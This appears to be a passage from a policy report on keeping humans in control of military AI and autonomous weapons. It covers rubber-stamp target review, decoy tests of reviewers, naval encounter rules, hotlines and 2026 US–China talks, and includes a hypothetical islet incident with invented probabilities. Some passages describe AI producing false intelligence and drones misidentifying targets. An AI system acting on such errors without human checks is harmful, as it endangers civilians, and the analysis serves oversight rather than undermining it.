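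One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which may be too strong. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly reported that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks while the governments argued, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. But the *Yinhe* dispute ended in an agreed inspection, while in 2026 armed Americans were about to board a ship in the middle of a war, and somebody might well have died if the crew had resisted.

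The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence services could be wrong about a ship's cargo long before chatbots existed. AI lets one analyst produce polished but false reports faster and in much greater numbers.

### When oversight is a formality or too slow

These cases support an old objection to human control, that the human may add nothing. Analysts quoted in Futurism's *Moral Hazard* argue that commanders and weapons operators who are supposed to verify AI-generated targets "may become too willing to defer to algorithmic recommendations". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish adds a reason why institutions may not mind. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. A reviewer with 20 seconds for each target fits that description well, since both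 the army and the manufacturer can say that a human approved the strike.

Human review is a formality in many existing arrangements, but an army can test whether this is true of its own reviewers. Airports already run a similar test by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that their staff inspect. An army could add false targets to the queue of proposed attacks, with a lock that prevents any attack on them, and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 60 out of 100, their true rejection rate for such targets is probably between 50% and 70%. The false targets also keep reviewers alert by ensuring that they see some wrong proposals.

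A low refusal rate is harder to interpret without decoys, since it could mean that the reviewers are careless or that the software is good. If the decoys show that reviewers catch almost nothing, the army should either give them more time and better information or admit that the software is choosing the targets, in which case the army would have to apply its limits on autonomous weapons.

People can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The Navy's inquiry made the narrower finding that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending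 towards them. On either account, more human control would not have saved the airliner, but a crew member with the authority to insist on rereading the display might have.

Another objection is that even an excellent reviewer may be too slow for missile defence. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second covers the last 25 km to a ship in 83 seconds, and one travelling at 800 metres a second covers it in 31. If eight arrive together, nobody can review every shot in time, and a navy that required approval for each one would lose ships.

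Supporters of human control can accept this without giving up much. Before an attack, officers can decide when to switch on the automatic mode, which directions the gun may cover and where friendly aircraft may fly. During the attack, a supervisor can still stop the gun. Patriot shows that such a veto can have little practical effect, so crews have to train to stop the weapon, including in exercises where the right decision is not to fire.

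The argument from speed is weaker for weapons that search for targets. Defenders have to stop an incoming missile before it hits, but an army that attacks a supply depot can usually wait ten minutes. Mobile launchers fall in between, because they may fire and drive away within five minutes. The army can do part of the check before a launcher appears. If reviewers have already established that nobody lives near a stretch of road and that no civilian traffic uses it at night, they only have to decide whether the object is a launcher. If that takes one minute instead of ten, the five reviewers could handle 300 proposals an hour. In a town, where people come and go all the time, reviewers can't rule out civilians in advance. The army then has to let some launchers escape or accept that it will sometimes hit civilian vehicles, such as buses.

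## Talking with rivals before and during a crisis

A navy can test how its own autonomous patrol boat reacts when another boat swerves towards it, but not how a rival's boat would react, because the rival keeps its software secret. Tests also can't show whether the rival would accept that a mistaken shot was an accident. The two governments have to talk to settle these questions. They can agree how their machines will behave near each other, arrange to explain accidents quickly, and give each other reasons to believe promises of restraint.

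Confidence-building measures lower the chance that rivals misread each other. They don't limit how many weapons a country owns, so governments that hardly trust each other can adopt them while UN treaty talks drag on. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) argues for using these Cold War tools to manage the risks of military AI.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre explain in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) why autonomous weapons make talking with rivals more necessary. Soldiers can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and adapt it to whatever happens. An autonomous system follows its program even when its commander would no longer want the result. A commander who sends one into a disputed area has therefore chosen some of its responses before knowing the situation. If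 the rival knows roughly what those responses are, it can at least avoid triggering them by accident.

### Definitions, notice and marking

Governments first have to agree on what their words mean. After the September 2026 summit, the White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that the United States and China had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's list of results calls the dialogue an "AI Dialogue" (Xinhua, 2026, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*).

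That mismatch is harmless, but one over the word "autonomous" might not be. Suppose two navies promise to keep autonomous boats 20 km from a border, and one of them thinks a boat with a supervisor does not count as autonomous. The first time such a boat goes closer than 20 km, the other navy will conclude that its rival is cheating. The UN experts' working characterisation is a reasonable starting point. Two rivals might do better with a list of particular boats and drones and their operating modes, which a watch officer could apply without legal advice.

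Rivals have long given each other advance notice of tests and deployments. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. Such notice helps only if it reaches the people watching for an attack. Norway told its neighbours weeks before it launched a research rocket in January 1995, but nobody passed the notice on to the Russian radar crews. The crews reported a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to authorise a nuclear launch.

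Governments could announce exercises with autonomous weapons near a rival's forces, the arrival of a new type of armed drone in a disputed area, and any switch to a more autonomous mode. When the allies in RAND's wargame made such a switch, China did not react. An agreed message would at least have ensured that China knew about it. Militaries update software too often to announce every update, but they could announce changes that alter how a weapon behaves around the other side's ships and aircraft.

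Marking, one of Horowitz and Scharre's proposals, would tell a crew whether anyone is steering the craft they have met. An uncrewed boat could show a particular light, or broadcast a code, whenever nobody is steering it. Ships already show lights at night to indicate that they are fishing, towing or unable to manoeuvre, so sailors are used to such signals. The mark would have to change with the boat's mode, because a boat with a remote pilot may be operating on its own minutes later if jamming cuts its link.

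A light also gives away the boat's position, so a navy would switch it off in a war. In peacetime, marking a boat as uncrewed may encourage a rival to ram or seize it. Lin-Greenberg's players were reluctant to retaliate for a lost drone, and a rival might expect the same reluctance. Marking therefore suits crowded waters where both navies mainly want to avoid collisions.

### Rules for encounters

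American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s shadowing each other at close range. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It forbids crews from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships and from shining searchlights at their bridges. Ships signal their intentions, and each side normally gives three to five days' warning of dangerous activities. Officers from both navies meet every year to review complaints.

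Sean Lynn-Jones, a political scientist, called the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union a "quiet success" in the title of a 1985 article, and serious incidents did become rarer. It is hard to tell how much the agreement contributed, because relations between the two countries were improving in 1972 anyway. Better evidence that it helped is that the navies kept up their contacts after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when relations were bad. But the rules could not settle where each side's ships were entitled to sail. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in part of the Black Sea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

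The text fits uncrewed craft badly. It defines an aircraft as "manned" and a warship as having a crew under naval discipline. It also relies on captains to judge how to keep their ships "well clear" of each other. Captains can adapt that distance to the weather, but programmers have to specify it as a number. If one navy's programmers choose 500 metres and the other's choose two kilometres, each navy's boats can behave as intended and still look threatening to the other navy.

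Horowitz and Scharre proposed filling the gap with an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the naval one. Later work on the idea has been modest. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, gave CNAS $100,000 to explore it, and the project brought together experts from AI companies, governments and armed forces. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant thought people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in total before then. The remark may be exaggerated, but it suggests that little detailed work existed.

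A first version for two navies could be short:

- Uncrewed boats stay at least one kilometre from the other side's vessels and give way to crewed ships.
- A boat may shoot down an incoming missile by itself, but a person must approve any shot at whoever fired it.
- A boat that loses its radio link turns away from the other side's forces and slows down.
- A navy that finds the other's stray craft reports it within a day and returns it.

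The second rule reduces risk more when rivals agree to follow it than when one country adopts it alone. In the invented example of two patrol boats, having a person approve replies cuts the yearly chance of an exchange of fire from 18% to 2% if both navies do it. If only one does, the chance is still about 10%, because the rival's boats reply automatically to the first navy's mistakes.

The last rule deals with disputes like the one in 2016, when China seized an American underwater drone. China returned the drone after five days, and a rule might have shortened the wait.

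### Hotlines that worked and hotlines that rang

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed the following June to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages give each side time to translate accurately and think.

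The Washington–Moscow hotline had its first serious test in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the two governments exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS Liberty, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel, and killed 34 of the crew. When American carrier aircraft took off towards the ship, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that nobody would mistake the flights for an attack on Egypt. This is probably the best precedent for an accident involving an autonomous weapon, because Washington explained an alarming movement before Moscow had to guess at its purpose.

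The hotline did not guarantee good faith. Two days later, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. In December 1979, President Carter used it to protest the Soviet military presence in Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter told him that was false.

Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where staff exchange short, routine notices in fixed formats, day and night. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees this as a useful model for an AI channel, partly because agreeing on the formats would force governments to work out technical and organisational questions in advance. But a government could report its own missile launches because it had ordered them, whereas the company that made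 an AI model may know about a failure before the government does.

That difficulty is smaller for weapons, since armies operate them. But an army that loses contact with a drone may know no more than its rival about what the drone hit. The cheap drones at Zaporizhzhia had no way to transmit what they hit, so their owners could not have explained an accident within the hour even if they had wanted to.

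A government may also fail to use a working hotline. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed without killing anyone. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it, and India publicly admitted the accident only two days later. A 2005 agreement required the two countries to announce ballistic missile tests, but it did not cover cruise missiles or accidents. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it might have if the missile had hit a town or if the two countries had already been in a crisis.

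Washington has found Beijing harder to reach. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to talk to him for hours. The two defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but in 2021 Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained that American calls on such lines rang for hours in an empty room. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary.

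There are at least two plausible reasons why China might not answer a call during a crisis. A Chinese officer may not be allowed to explain anything until the leadership has decided what happened, so answering would only be embarrassing. China also objects to American patrols near its coast, and in June 2023 its defence minister, Li Shangfu, said the way to prevent incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to stay away. If China believes that fear of an incident keeps American forces at a distance, it has a reason not to make incidents safer. The two sides would have to agree on who answers, how quickly, and what that person may say without seeking approval, because better equipment would solve neither problem.

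### Unofficial talks between experts

Scientists and retired officers can discuss subjects that diplomats cannot yet raise. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The two governments disagreed about a test ban, but the project showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign instruments on its territory. It also produced data on how well the seismometers could detect explosions.

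Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have met since 2019 to discuss AI and national security, and have worked on a shared glossary. They could also run joint simulations of encounters between uncrewed boats to find out which rules lead to collisions. The simulations would use invented software so that neither side reveals its own.

Unofficial meetings are limited because no participant can make commitments on behalf of a navy. Chinese participants may also find it risky to depart from their government's position. An unofficial meeting has succeeded if one of its proposals later appears in an official draft, and a series that leads only to more meetings has probably failed.

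### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was the two leaders' first such statement, and an easy one to make, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine that could launch nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to verify compliance, and it did not cover conventional weapons or the software that warns of an attack.

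In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), although American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. The governments have also not announced who will staff the channel or what should follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

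It is unclear whether the channel would cover weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparations, described it as a way to warn the other government about a serious incident involving a country's AI models. Al-Sayed's example is an AI agent that hacks into a rival's infrastructure. A patrol drone that shoots at a fishing boat might count as an AI incident, a military incident, both or neither.

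According to China's September list, the Chinese and American militaries promised to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on such working-level contacts could make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

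Officers then met on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels for managing crises, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). It was the working group's fourth meeting, and China's defence ministry described its aim as avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation", according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that other officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how the two sides had followed their existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

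Neither side's account of these meetings mentions a signed memorandum or uncrewed craft. In mid-November, the Russian magazine *Profil* relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the American administration were slowing the memorandum. The annual review would still be a sensible place to start discussing encounter rules for drones, because the officers there already deal with ships and aircraft that come too close.

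#### Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. He described the agreement in three ways, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
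- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These commitments are different. The first covers every military decision, including a ship's gun selecting which missile to shoot at. The second would allow autonomous weapons for anything short of a "major" action. The third applies only when a major operation begins, so once a general had launched an offensive, any number of drones could select their own targets within it.

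"Involved" is just as vague. It could mean that a person must approve each attack, or only that someone must have switched the weapon on. "Major" might refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths or the target. A single shot from a patrol boat probably wouldn't count as major under any of these definitions, even though such a shot is one of the likelier ways an autonomous weapon could start a crisis.

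Voice of America reported in November that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), but that phrase refers to AI in general. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but without a written text, a Chinese officer could not look up what his country had promised. The two presidents' next planned meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, is an obvious chance to put the agreement in writing.

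### Contacts with Russia

The United States and Russia have more experience of crisis lines, including in wars where both had forces. From 2015, American and Russian officers in the Middle East spoke regularly by telephone to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. The arrangement depended on honest answers. In February 2018, American officers saw fighters massing near an American-backed position and contacted the Russians, who denied that the fighters were theirs. When the fighters attacked, American air strikes killed many of them, including Russian mercenaries.

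The American and Russian militaries opened another line after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. By November 2022, the Americans had used it once, to raise concerns about Russian operations near important infrastructure. In March 2023, an American Reaper drone crashed after an encounter with a Russian fighter over the Black Sea. The United States said the fighter had struck the drone's propeller, but Russia denied any contact. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, as did their top generals. That was soon enough after the loss of a remotely piloted drone with nobody aboard, but a day would be a long time to wait if an autonomous drone had sunk a crewed ship. In February 2026, the two countries agreed to restore high-level military talks, which had stopped in late 2021.

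The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which link Washington and Moscow, have survived Russia's 2023 suspension of its participation in the New START treaty on nuclear weapons. Russia promised to keep giving notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. The centres can also take on new subjects. In October 2016, the Obama administration reportedly used the link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The centres could carry notices about autonomous weapons with their existing staff and equipment.

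Such notices could be useful but might settle little, as one night in September 2025 shows. About 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Belarus, Russia's ally, had warned Poland that drones were coming, as a Polish general confirmed. The warning gave Polish crews time to prepare, but it could not establish Russia's intent. Poland still concluded that the incursion was deliberate, while Russia denied having targets in Poland.

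Washington and Moscow have no public agreement on how uncrewed forces should behave near each other. Ukrainian and Russian uncrewed forces meet far more often, but the two countries are at war, and neither will tell the other how its drones choose targets. At most, talks between them could realistically cover places where both have reason to fear a mistake, such as the area around a nuclear power station.

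### Cheating, secrets and broken contacts

Critics worry that talks give rivals time to cheat, as they did the Soviet Union before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961. Lawfare adds that a government can lie about its plans more easily when the technology leaves little evidence of them. Software leaves little such evidence. But cheating is less of a danger with a hotline or an encounter rule, because neither requires anyone to stop arming. If one navy breaks a one-kilometre rule, the other can also record the breach on camera.

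Lawfare also argues that rules give states agreed terms for accusing one another of cheating. If two navies have never defined a safe distance, the one that complains about a near miss has no shared standard to cite.

Talks can still waste time if one side uses them to delay limits it dislikes. Governments can reduce this risk by setting deadlines and starting with small steps that are easy to check, such as naming the officers who will answer the hotline. If naming them takes a year, the rest of the talks are unlikely to go well.

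Talks, like observed exercises, may also reveal behaviour that a rival can exploit. A rival that knows a navy's boats turn away from any vessel within a kilometre, for example, can herd them out of a disputed channel with a few trawlers. The navy could disclose how its boats behave in peacetime but keep their sensors and wartime settings secret. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information. A rival would still be able to exploit some behaviour, and the navy could respond by sending a ship with a crew who can judge when to stand their ground.

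The best-supported objection is that talks lapse when governments need them. China suspended several military contacts with the United States, including maritime safety talks, in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two sides therefore stopped reviewing dangerous encounters when they had particular reason to review them. The contacts resumed only after a summit in November 2023.

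A government can punish a rival by cancelling a meeting because meetings look like a favour. It gains less by ignoring notices that its own crews depend on, which may be why missile launch notices between Washington and Moscow outlasted many of their other arrangements. Contacts should therefore be routine and frequent, and junior officers should run them. Each side should also plan for the line to fail, and set its weapons to remain safe when nobody answers.

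### One hour after a mistaken shot

The earlier invented example of the outpost on a disputed islet shows what a channel can do. The outpost's patrol drone is on crisis settings, which let it shoot down uncrewed aircraft near the islet on its own. At 14:00, it misidentifies the neighbour's small coastguard plane as an explosive drone and destroys it, killing the four people aboard. The neighbour has missile boats at sea, and its officers want to strike the outpost before it can launch anything else.

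| Time | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The drone shoots down the plane | The same |
| 14:05 | The outpost believes it has stopped an attack; the neighbour has lost contact with its plane | The same, but the neighbour's duty officer asks whether the outpost has fired |
| 14:12 | The outpost's crew study the video, see a crewed plane and report to their headquarters | The crew see the same thing, and their duty officer replies: "Our drone fired. Nobody ordered an attack." |
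| 14:20 | Headquarters starts drafting a statement; the neighbour sends its missile boats forward | The outpost locks its missiles and lands its armed drones, which the neighbour can see on radar |
| 14:35 | The outpost sees the boats coming and launches its other drones | A rescue ship gets safe passage to the wreck; the missile boats stay where they are |
| 15:00 | The neighbour's cabinet meets, with four dead, more drones in the air and no explanation | The cabinet meets, with four dead, an admission and no drones in the air |

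The channel cannot help during the first 12 minutes, because the outpost does not yet know what happened. After that, it saves time only because the duty officer may send a short factual message without waiting for a minister's approval. The message should not guess at the cause. If the officer blames a software fault and investigators later find that a person chose the wrong setting, the neighbour will doubt the next explanation too.

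The neighbour may not believe the message, since an attacker would also want to call its attack an accident. In this example, the cabinet initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

| What the neighbour sees | Chance of this after an accident | Chance of this after an attack | Resulting belief in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
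| Nothing, because there is no channel | – | – | 50% |
| A quick explanation | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| A quick explanation, and the armed drones land | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| Silence on a working channel | 10% | 70% | 12.5% |

Each figure in the last column is the chance of seeing the evidence after an accident, divided by the sum of its chances after an accident and after an attack. For a quick explanation, that is 0.9 divided by 1.2. Landing the drones is more convincing than words because it weakens the outpost's defences, which a government carrying out an attack would rarely accept. Patell and Guest call this a costly signal. They also cite research suggesting that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible, so years of accurate notices about small things could help in a crisis like this.

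Landing the drones is also risky, because a neighbour that wanted the islet could send a plane into danger on purpose, wait for the drones to land, and attack. The outpost should therefore keep its cable-controlled gun ready and land the drones for a fixed period, perhaps an hour, which it can extend if the missile boats stay back.

In this example, the most damaging outcome is an unanswered call. The cabinet would remain undecided if there were no channel, but when everyone expects the channel to work, silence looks like guilt. A cut cable or a sleeping duty officer could then push the neighbour towards a strike. The two governments need a second route, such as a direct number at each embassy, and they need to know quickly when either route fails. The operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline have long checked their line by sending each other test messages every hour, often passages from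 books.
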